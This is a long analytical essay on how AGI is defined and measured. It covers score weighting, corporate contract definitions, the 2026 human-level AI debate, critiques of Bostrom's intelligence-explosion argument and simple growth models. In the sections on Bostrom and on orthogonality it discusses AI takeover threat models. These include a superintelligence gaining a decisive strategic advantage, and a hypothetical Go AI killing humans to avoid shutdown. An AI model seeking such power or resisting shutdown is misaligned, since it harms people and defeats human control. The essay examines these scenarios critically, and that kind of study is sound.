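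The scores are now old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results for only those two models, and a paper from November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still used the 2025 table. Newer models have better results on other tests, but nobody can convert these into a total score. For example, according to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

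It is also uncertain what a high total would predict. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes using a score to describe how a system did on certain tests from using it to predict how the system will do elsewhere, which requires evidence from the new setting. The paper cites a comparison that ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires and by their behavior on related tasks. The two rankings did not match, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Those are attitudes rather than abilities, so this is only a warning about the ten domains, but it shows that a test that works for people may not work for a machine.

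Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice for calculating the total score, and that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to using an ordinary average because a very strong domain can make up for a very weak one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores together and takes the tenth root, is pulled down much more by weak domains. On nearly the same figures, GPT-5 gets 58% from the ordinary average and 16% from the geometric mean. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results of a range of such methods, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

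Strictly, the geometric mean for GPT-5 should be zero, because one of its domain scores is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with one in a million. The choice of replacement matters a great deal, since one in a hundred would give GPT-5 roughly 40% and one in a trillion would give it roughly 4%. Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that GPT-5 scored on a version of ARC. This is weak support, since almost any strict measure or hard test gives a low score.

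The idea behind the stricter averages still has some merit. Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 3 points out of 10 would add only 3 points to its ordinary total, the same as a 3-point gain in, say, musical hearing. But being able to remember what its users told it last week would probably make the model much more useful at work than better musical hearing would.

### How weights decide a ranking

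A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose two systems take tests of the five abilities, with each test marked out of 100.

| | Human-like reasoning | Designing AI | Modelling people | Using language | Forecasting | Average, equal weights | Average, designing AI counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 95 | 60 | 73 | 74.2 |
| System B | 70 | 50 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 74 | 70 |

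With equal weights, B is slightly more intelligent. If designing AI counts twice, the averages are (365 + 80)/6 = 74.2 for A and (370 + 50)/6 = 70 for B, so A is clearly more intelligent, even though neither system has changed.

A weight of less than double is enough to reverse the ranking. Subtracting B's scores from A's gives 20, 30, −45, 15 and −25, which add up to −5. A is 30 points ahead at designing AI, so raising that ability's weight from 1 to anything above 1 1/6 puts A in front. The type of average also matters. With equal weights, the geometric mean is about 70 for A and 73 for B, which increases B's lead from 1 point to about 3.

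Someone worried about an intelligence explosion might reasonably look only at the second column, where A leads 80 to 50, and someone worried about manipulation only at the third, where B leads 85 to 40, so no weighting suits both of them.

Changing the weights can't always reverse a ranking. If A had done at least as well as B on all five tests and better on one, it would have ranked higher under any set of positive weights, and A would be said to dominate B. Dominance is the only kind of ranking here that doesn't require deciding what matters most, but often neither system dominates the other, as with A and B.

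### Levels, charters and contracts

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do, rather than giving it a single number. The performance levels are "emerging" (about equal to an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (better than 90% of skilled adults), "virtuoso" (better than 99%) and "superhuman". Skilled adults here are people who have the skill being tested, so a system that is competent at translation does at least as well as a typical translator.

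This scheme can classify chess engines, which are superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI", and thought that most people's idea of AGI corresponded to the next level, "competent AGI". That level requires at least median skilled performance on most mental tasks, so a system can reach it while failing at some. But the scheme doesn't settle which tasks count, as Fletcher and Khan point out, so "most" has no definite meaning.

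Companies' definitions have the same gap. Google has described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has written that people often take it to mean AI that matches human performance at all tasks. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI". He would use it once AI agents could do half of all jobs, weighted by pay, well enough that an employer would hire them without realising they were AI.

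OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this standard, plumbing and nursing count because people pay for them, but writing a diary doesn't. A system that waits for instructions might not qualify, however clever it is, because the definition requires autonomy.

For several years, Microsoft had commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse when OpenAI achieved AGI, so a great deal of money depended on the term. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019 onwards. The charter's wording was too vague for a contract, and in December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a different test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest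 investors, about $100 billion.

That is at least measurable, but it doesn't measure intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. The clause also meant that OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one (Microsoft, 2025).

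The panel was part of the contract for six months. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone.

OpenAI's contract with Amazon may also have included an AGI condition. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the investment would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or preparing to go public. GeekWire found that the published filing blacks out the condition, so the link to AGI remains unconfirmed. Amazon has since paid the whole sum, according to Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*.

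No publicly known contract now depends on the definition of AGI, and people at the companies use the word more freely. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler takes this as an admission that AGI is now a marketing term. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

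### The 2026 dispute over human-level AI

Academics had already made a more careful case for the same conclusion. In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They answer yes, starting from the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They accept that there is no exact threshold, but think that people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it.

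Chen and colleagues judge machines as we judge each other, by what they say and do rather than by how they work inside. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because hardly any people achieve it. They think the best language models have passed the lower two.

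They also reject several extra requirements. OpenAI's charter requires autonomy, but they argue that an oracle that answered every question correctly and never did anything unprompted would still be intelligent. They also don't think it matters that models need far more data than children, because a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took one year. By Chollet's definition, those two players differ in intelligence. The two sides disagree about whether learning speed is part of intelligence, not about how models learn or how well they perform.

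Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, attacks the definition itself. Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, makes three charges against it:

- It is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually understood as tasks that require intelligence.
- It is too broad, because a system that merely mimicked intelligence would satisfy it. Someone who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to show that his nugget isn't pyrite.
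- It lists effects of intelligence, such as skill at mathematics, instead of what intelligence is. Feser thinks that it is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to another.

He concludes from the second charge that the argument begs the question by assuming what it sets out to prove. If mimicry is enough to satisfy the definition, then satisfying it doesn't prove that a model is doing more than mimicking.

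The circularity objection is the easiest to answer, because Chen and colleagues could replace "cognitive tasks" with a list. They would then have to justify their choice of tasks and weights, as everyone else does.

The charge of begging the question is more serious, and whether it succeeds depends on what kind of thing intelligence is. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a computer's checkmate is a real checkmate, because checkmate consists entirely in making the right moves. Chen and colleagues treat intelligence as being like checkmate, a functional property that depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Feser treats it as being like gold. He is right that their definition assumes the first view with little argument, but his own argument assumes the second. He says we already know that computers only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical properties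 of symbols and not to their meanings. A critic could ask why responding to physical properties in a sufficiently complicated way wouldn't amount to grasping meanings, given that brain cells are physical too.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, makes a related objection with a better example. In principle, somebody could write down a sensible reply to every possible typed message and store the replies in a gigantic table. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't be defined as producing good outputs. Such a table would be impossible to build, since 30 symbols allow about 10^1477 messages of 1,000 characters and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Maudlin regards the size as beside the point, and he is right as far as the definition is concerned. But the size matters a lot when outputs are used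 as evidence about real machines. A language model fits in a data centre, so it can't be storing replies this way and must be working them out by some more compact method. Whether that method counts as intelligence remains open, and the table example does little to settle it.

Daniel Story's objection, also at Daily Nous, is the most damaging to the commentary as written. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by comparison with people. When critics say that many human tasks involve a body, they reply that requiring a body shows a bias towards humans, and that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent. Story points out that their own definition has the same bias, because the alien might be highly intelligent and still be unable to do many things people can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the same article for a similar slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial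 general intelligence".

Feser's question matters less for arguments about superintelligence than it may seem to. If a machine merely simulates designing a better machine, and the result works, a better machine now exists. Feser could accept this and still deny that anything in the process was intelligent.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones shows how much the case for calling today's systems AGI depends on the definition. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checked several types of definition against the strong claim that these systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on human mental tests or learning efficiency, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence about AI replacing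 workers. He did the scoring himself, nobody has yet repeated it, and the models have improved a lot since.

### Is there a definition that doesn't depend on the choice of tasks?

Angshul Majumdar thinks this kind of disagreement is unavoidable. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that every definition of AGI depends on a distribution of tasks, meaning which tasks come up and how often. On this view, anyone who calls a system AGI must also specify the set of tasks, how performance is measured, and a budget for time, memory and other resources. Without these, Majumdar writes, the claim is undefined rather than false.

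In the simplest version, a system's generality is its average performance over the tasks, weighted by how often each one comes up. In the example with A and B, equal weights describe a world where all five kinds of task are equally common, and the double weight describes a world where designing AI comes up twice as often as any other kind. Legg and Hutter's formula also depends on such a weighting, though it looks impartial. Its weights 2^(−K(μ)) are a distribution over environments, and Leike and Hutter showed how much the scores depend on that distribution.

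However, the argument is weaker than it first appears, because Majumdar defines AGI relative to a distribution, so the result is unsurprisingly relative to one too. Someone like Feser, who thinks intelligence is the ability to form concepts and reason with them, would reject that definition and needn't accept the conclusion.

Another definition needs no distribution over tasks. It requires a machine to do at least as well as a particular person on every task in a list, so it doesn't matter how often each task comes up. Someone still has to choose the list and the person, and Majumdar rightly says that "human-level" is vague because people differ so much, but these choices don't involve weighting the tasks. The drawback is that the standard is very strict. A machine that proved deep theorems and cured diseases would fail if it was slightly worse than the chosen person at one card game. Relaxing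 "every task" to "most tasks", as Morris and colleagues do, brings back the question of how to count tasks.

How much the distribution matters depends on the systems being compared. If one system is 10 points ahead of another on 95 tasks out of 100 and 10 points behind on the other five, the second comes out ahead only if those five tasks make up more than half of the total weight. Such a weighting is possible but would be hard to defend. A small change in the weights was enough to change the result for A and B because they were close to begin with.

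Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can destroy a system's status as AGI. How alarming this is depends on what counts as small. If performance on each task is scored from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the weight from some tasks to others can change the average by at most 0.01. A system with an average of 0.90 could lose its status if the threshold was 0.90, but would keep it if the threshold was 0.80. The yes-or-no label can therefore change even when the score barely does. This limit doesn't apply if every task changes slightly, for example because somebody rewords every question. A system could do well on all the original questions and badly on all the new ones, so it is worth testing systems on reworded questions.

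He also argues that no procedure can reliably certify AGI, including one that the system runs on itself. The argument draws on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide how every other program will behave. But this only rules out a method that works for every possible system, and people can still learn a lot about a particular one. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit, testers could in principle run the system on all of them.

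Majumdar concludes that plans for AI to improve itself are ill-posed if they rely on the AI certifying its own generality. Good's machine doesn't need to do that. It only has to find out whether the next machine is better at designing machines, which it can do by giving both machines some design problems and comparing the results.

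## How a change of meaning can carry an argument

It does no harm to have several definitions of general intelligence, as long as each argument uses only one of them. If a word changes its meaning partway through an argument, the conclusion may not follow. Logicians call this mistake equivocation. For example, "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark" reaches a false conclusion because "light" refers first to weight and then to colour. Several critics have accused Nick Bostrom of equivocating on the word "intelligence" in *Superintelligence*, the book that brought Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to a wide public.

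### Fodor's three senses

James Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, makes the accusation in the most detail. He thinks Bostrom never quite sets out his argument in one place, so he reconstructs it:

1. Within decades or centuries, people will probably build a superintelligence, a system that exceeds human performance in virtually all mental domains of interest.
2. Some superintelligent system would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased.
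3. It would then probably take most of the resources in the reachable universe for its own purposes.
4. Those purposes would probably conflict with human values.

Fodor adds three premises about whether people should put money and careers into preventing this, but the dispute over "intelligence" concerns the first four. He finds Bostrom using the word in three ways:

- **Human range:** the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do.
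- **Single quantity:** general effectiveness at thinking, measured by one number, much as an IQ score is.
- **Planning skill:** skill at prediction, planning and choosing the means to an end.

A machine could be generally intelligent in one sense of the term and not in another. Planning is only one of the many things humans can do, so a machine could plan well and still lack most human abilities. It could also get a very high IQ score and be useless at building better AI.

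According to Fodor, Bostrom uses "intelligence" in different senses at different points, including in his argument about the "takeoff", the jump from human-level AI to something far beyond it. Bostrom expects this to be quick for much the same reason as Good, that a machine better than people at mental tasks in general would also be better at designing machines. Fodor points out that AI design is guaranteed to be among the machine's skills only if "intelligence" means the human range of abilities. But the claim that its intelligence would then grow exponentially treats intelligence as a single quantity.

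Bostrom's formula for the process appears in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is roughly the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the machine supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence I, the formula becomes dI/dt = cI/R, where c is a constant and R is the recalcitrance. If R also stays constant, I grows like money at compound interest. Fodor objects that if intelligence is a collection of separate skills, there is no single number I to put in the formula, and that if it is a single number, a machine with a high I needn't be good at designing AI.

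Bostrom thinks a machine that overtook people could soon acquire all six of his "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. A machine with the whole range of human abilities could acquire them, but Fodor thinks one with only planning skill probably couldn't, because things like persuading people take much more than planning.

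Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible. Fodor finds this plausible for a machine that is merely good at planning. But the human range of abilities includes thinking about moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry and criticising one's own desires. He considers it extremely unlikely that a machine good at all of this would see no reason to do anything except make paperclips.

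He gives these verdicts, which he admits are vague and subjective:

| Outcome | Human range | Single quantity | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick takeoff | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Fodor's table has no column in which all four outcomes are likely, which he considers fatal to Bostrom's argument. But some of the entries are questionable. Fodor defines the single quantity as general effectiveness at thinking, then rates a machine with a great deal of it as highly unlikely to become good at strategy, research and hacking. A measure of effective thinking should include at least some of those skills.

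### Davis's review and MIRI's reply

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with one well-defined value. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought the case for a quick takeoff was much weaker without this assumption. Speed, memory and brain size are real quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence.

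Davis also doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points to the fairly small increase in brain size that made humans so much more powerful than other apes. Davis replied that the much larger increases that came earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to us as we are to mice. Davis asked what would happen if it was more like what an elephant is to a mouse.

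The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, published a response, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which argues that Davis was attacking stronger claims than Bostrom had made. Bostrom never says that intelligence can be infinite or that it would make a machine omnipotent. One of his example curves does reach infinity after eighteen months, but he adds that physical limits would prevent this and that his equations are only illustrations. He also writes that a profile of many abilities could replace the single number. He imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and says we would have no idea what it could do, since it might just be extraordinarily good at IQ tests.

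MIRI is right about what Bostrom wrote, but Davis had predicted this defence, and his real question was whether the argument still works without the simplification. MIRI's better answer is David Chalmers's version of the argument, which avoids the word "intelligence" and applies Good's reasoning to programming ability alone. Programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities, so those should increase rapidly too, unless something gets in the way.

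This version leaves no room for a change in the meaning of "intelligence", but it depends heavily on the correlation. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, so giving a child bigger shoes wouldn't improve their reading. Chalmers's argument requires that improvements in programming *cause* improvements in other abilities, or at least that something causes both. MIRI lists this among the most important questions, and asks whether an AI's other abilities might lag far behind the one that grows explosively. For example, an AI might become a thousand times better at programming without getting any better at understanding people.

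Davis and MIRI also disagreed about speed. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, Davis wrote, A can do anything B can, given ten times as long, so running faster only saves time. MIRI replied that saving time was exactly what worried Bostrom. A group of AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. Both points are correct. Davis's is about what a machine can eventually do, and MIRI's is about who does it first, which matters a great deal in a contest. MIRI accepted that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, the fast thinkers would have to wait while somebody built it.

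### Hanson's comparison with "betterness"

In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson mocked the idea of a general theory of intelligence with a parody about a grand theory of betterness. In the parody, somebody discovers the beginnings of the theory and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised. This helps them improve the theory, which makes them better still. Soon they can run the best business, win elections or build the best weapons, and perhaps rule the world. Hanson's mock conclusion was that we had better make sure the first person to discover the theory is very nice.

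Nobody worries about this, because a good haircut and a good joke have nothing in common except that people like them. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is nearly as loose a word. When people call a person, a company or a machine intelligent, they mainly mean that it has many useful mental abilities, and there is usually no quick way to improve many different abilities at once. He allows that someone who has taken a drug that makes it hard to think will get better at almost everything when it wears off, but he thinks similar improvements are rare in a mind that already works properly.

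One reader replied that haircuts and jokes have no common mechanism, but different kinds of thinking might. The blogger Scott Alexander develops this idea in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) by comparing intelligence to physical strength. People say that a heavyweight boxer is stronger than somebody's grandmother without believing in a mysterious essence of strength. They mean that he would win at lifting, wrestling and gripping, which they can group together because the same things, such as youth, health and hormones, improve all three. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, which is only slightly lower than the 0.76 correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands.

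Strength could even "explode". Suppose someone puts steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and get stronger. Alexander thinks AI has something similar in large neural networks, which tend to improve at many tasks when developers make them bigger and train them on more data. If AI became better than people at designing chips, it could help build even bigger networks. He adds that this shows only that an intelligence explosion makes sense as an idea, not that one will happen.

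MIRI makes a related point with an imaginary merchant in ancient Sumer, who notices that writing lets people pass on good ideas and that good ideas lead to more good ideas. He predicts that society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. He would have been roughly right, even though there is no such single quantity and he couldn't have said which discoveries would come when.

Hanson's comparison therefore fails as a general argument, because it assumes that abilities have no common cause, and in AI they seem to have one. When Fodor's readers suggested that a few basic factors might explain most reasoning, Fodor answered in 2018 that both human minds and the history of AI research suggested otherwise. His evidence from AI is weaker now, since developers have used much the same training method to build systems that translate, program and do mathematics.

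But Hanson has a better case against the scenario he cares most about, in which one small team has a brilliant idea and quickly overtakes the rest of the world. The common cause that Alexander describes is scale, which is expensive and can be bought by competitors too. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage in which Hanson compares brains to cities, where the overall plan matters less than getting many details to work well. If he is right, there may be no single insight that would put one team so far ahead.

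### Growth with two abilities

Fodor's objection to a quick takeoff assumes that self-reinforcing growth needs a single quantity, but one of his readers pointed out that several abilities could reinforce each other.

Let x be an AI system's skill at training models and y its skill at programming. Better programming produces better tools for training, and better training produces models that are better at programming. Neither skill improves itself directly:

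- x increases at a rate of a × y per year, so dx/dt = ay.
- y increases at a rate of b × x per year, so dy/dt = bx.

Differentiating the first equation gives d²x/dt² = a × dy/dt, and substituting the second gives d²x/dt² = abx. The solutions are combinations of e^(√(ab)t), which grows, and e^(−√(ab)t), which shrinks. After a while only the growing part matters, so x and y both grow exponentially at a rate of √(ab).

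If a = 0.5 and b = 0.08, the rate is √0.04 = 0.2, or about 20% a year, and both skills double roughly every three and a half years. If both start at 1, they develop like this:

| Year | Training skill, x | Programming skill, y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 95.5 | 38.2 |
| 30 | 706 | 282 |

Training skill ends up at 2.5 times programming skill and stays there. Someone who came across this system in year 20 might reasonably describe its progress with one number, because both skills would be growing at the same rate. Self-improvement could therefore make a system look as if it had a single quantity of intelligence, even if it started with two separate abilities. (Fodor's reader actually asked for more than the example needs, namely that all the system's basic growth rates be positive. Here they are 0.2 and −0.2, and one positive rate is enough.)

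Fodor accepted that abilities might reinforce each other, but said that Bostrom hadn't argued for this. He also thought there might be dozens of abilities, some of which held others back.

Having dozens of abilities doesn't in itself prevent exponential growth. If the abilities form a ring in which each one improves the next, the growth rate is the geometric mean of the strengths of the links. A ring of ten abilities where nine links have a strength of 0.5 and one has a strength of 0.0005 still grows at about 0.25 a year. A weak link slows the growth surprisingly little, though a link with a strength of zero stops it from being exponential.

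Abilities that hold each other back are a more serious problem. If b were −0.08, so that better training skill made programming worse, x would rise for about six years to 2.7 times its starting value, and by then y would have fallen to zero. Fodor could be right that some abilities interfere with each other like this, and only evidence about real systems can show how often.

### A bottleneck

Now suppose that improving x needs a third ability, z, which doesn't improve. Let z be judgement about which ideas are worth trying. However good the system is at programming, it can't improve its training methods faster than its judgement allows. The equation for x becomes

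dx/dt = a × (the smaller of y and z),

and the equation for y stays the same. If z is fixed at 10, nothing changes at first, because y starts at 1 and programming is what limits progress. But y reaches 10 after about 13 years. From then on, x rises by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points a year and no more:

| Year | x without the bottleneck | x with the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 95.5 | 58 |
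| 30 | 706 | 108 |

By year 30, x is growing by less than 5% a year, and the rate is still falling. Programming skill keeps improving, but the extra skill doesn't help improve training. An observer in year 10 would have seen a perfect exponential curve, so a period of exponential growth is poor evidence that there is no bottleneck ahead.

The result depends on how well one ability can replace another. Perhaps a good programmer can make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas. If dx/dt = a√(yz), for example, in the long run x grows with the cube of time. That is slower than any exponential, but skill still becomes about a thousand times greater when the time is ten times longer. If programming could replace judgement completely, exponential growth would return. If judgement improved on its own at 5% a year but programming couldn't replace it, x would eventually grow at 5% a year.

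Hanson had raised a similar issue in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson observed that tools often help improve other tools, and that a group of tools sometimes goes through a "storm" of mutual improvement. These storms usually end quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

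His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build even better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools hadn't made it dramatically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In the model, these insights would be z, because the team couldn't speed them up. Yudkowsky attributed much of the difference between Engelbart's failure and the success of human brains to how quickly the results of one improvement feed into the next. This amounts to saying that a or b was too small.

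Fodor's claim that a quick takeoff is "highly unlikely" if intelligence isn't a single quantity is therefore too strong. But he is right that Bostrom's formula can't show that a takeoff would be quick. For that, Bostrom would need evidence that the abilities involved in AI research reinforce each other strongly and that every essential one can improve. The poor judgement of AI agents in the 2026 research tests suggests that judgement could be the bottleneck, and whether it can improve quickly enough is an empirical question.

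### Powers and goals

Fodor is right that planning skill alone wouldn't give a machine superpowers such as hacking or persuasion. But this does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, because a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has these abilities by definition. Fodor's first premise, which concerns whether anyone will build such a system, is harder to settle.

A machine might also be dangerous without all six superpowers. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) suggests that the most dangerous AI might have only a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow ability. For example, a system that could break into any computer might not need to be good at much else.

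Fodor's point about goals is the most serious of the three, and philosophers have made it independently. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the case for existential risk (a risk of human extinction) to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. A machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, while the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

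Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story about AI risk, this machine realises that it can't win if somebody switches it off, so killing all humans would improve its chances. To think of that, it must be able to look beyond the board, but apparently it never considers that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a machine that can think about its off switch should also be able to think about its goal. In a reply the same year, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) accepted that their version of the argument captures an important part of how many researchers think about the risk.

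One answer is that the machine could have the thought and not act on it. Being switched off matters to a Go machine because it prevents a win, but the suffering of others matters to it only if it already cares about suffering. It could consider the claim that some things are more important than Go, judge importance by its own goal, and conclude that the claim is false. MIRI made a similar point to Davis, who couldn't see why it would be technically difficult to make an AI follow human morality once the AI understood it. MIRI replied that people often understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them.

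Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply. They doubt that an agent can have moral insight without any motivation to act on it, and they want an argument that this is possible. Moral philosophers have disagreed about this since at least the eighteenth century, when David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, and Immanuel Kant held that reason can. Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis fits well with Hume's view but doesn't require it.

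Fodor's readers mentioned famous intellectuals who made terrible moral mistakes, and sociopaths who do well at most human tasks but lack ordinary concern for others. These people have roughly the human range of abilities, and some have had plenty of time to reflect, so they are some evidence that this range doesn't guarantee good goals. They are weaker evidence that a machine with the same range might want only paperclips, because even very bad people mostly want familiar things such as power, money or revenge. But Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend on paperclips, because a machine with a decisive advantage and an ordinary desire for power would be dangerous enough.

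So Fodor may be right that a machine with the full range of human abilities is unlikely to have absurd goals, but people could still have good reason to worry about its goals. His objection to Bostrom's reasoning still holds, however. A machine that only plans can't question its goals, so it is easy to believe that it could have any goal at all. Anyone who says the same of a machine that can do everything people can needs a separate argument that thinking about its goals wouldn't improve them.

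## Why intelligence may not be like the speed of a processor

Davis and Fodor both doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can simply have more of. Clock speed helps make this doubt precise. Computer buyers used to treat it as the measure of a computer's quality, but it works very well for comparing some pairs of processors and very badly for others.

### When a faster clock means a faster computer

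Suppose two processors are identical except that one runs at 2 GHz and the other at 3 GHz. A program that takes 30 seconds on the slower chip takes 20 on the faster one, whether it sorts names or simulates the weather, as long as it is processor-bound, meaning that it spends its time computing and not waiting for something else. A program that computes for 3 seconds and waits 27 seconds for a disk would only improve from 30 seconds to 29.

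Within a series, then, clock speed works the way some people think intelligence does. One number ranks all the chips in the same order for every processor-bound task.

This stops working when the chips have different architectures. The time a program takes is

running time = instructions × cycles per instruction ÷ clock speed.

The number of instructions depends on which operations the chip offers, and the number of cycles depends on how its circuits carry them out. Two chips from the same series have the same values for both, so they differ only in clock speed. Chips from different series may differ in all three.

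Imaginary processor A runs at 4 GHz but has no hardware for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic with numbers like 0.002 or 3.14). It has to build each floating-point operation out of simpler ones, which takes 20 cycles. Imaginary processor B runs at only 3 GHz but has the hardware, so it needs one cycle. Both need one cycle for each integer (whole-number) operation.

| Task | Processor A (4 GHz) | Processor B (3 GHz) |
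|---|---|---|
| 12 billion integer operations | 12 ÷ 4 = 3 seconds | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 seconds |
| 12 billion floating-point operations | 12 × 20 ÷ 4 = 60 seconds | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 seconds |

A finishes the first task one second before B but takes fifteen times as long as B on the second task. Which processor is faster therefore depends on what it is used for. If a program mixes the two kinds of operation, A finishes first only when fewer than one operation in 57 is floating-point. To be faster than B at both tasks, A would need a clock speed above 60 GHz, roughly ten times that of the fastest processors on sale.

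For decades, some processors have outperformed others with higher clock speeds. In the 1990s Intel found that many buyers judged processors by clock speed alone, so it published an index based on test programs to give them a better measure. A 486 chip running at 100 MHz scored 435 on the index, while a Pentium, Intel's next design, scored 510 at only 60 MHz. In 2001 Steve Jobs showed an audience an 867 MHz Apple computer finishing a task in 45 seconds, while a Pentium 4 with nearly twice the clock speed took 82 seconds. Apple had an incentive to pick a task that favored its computer, but the result still shows how poor a guide to performance clock speed can be.

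Clock speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster clocks use more power and produce more heat, but computers kept getting faster. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024 on a standard set of test programs, and the fitted line rises by about one point a year.

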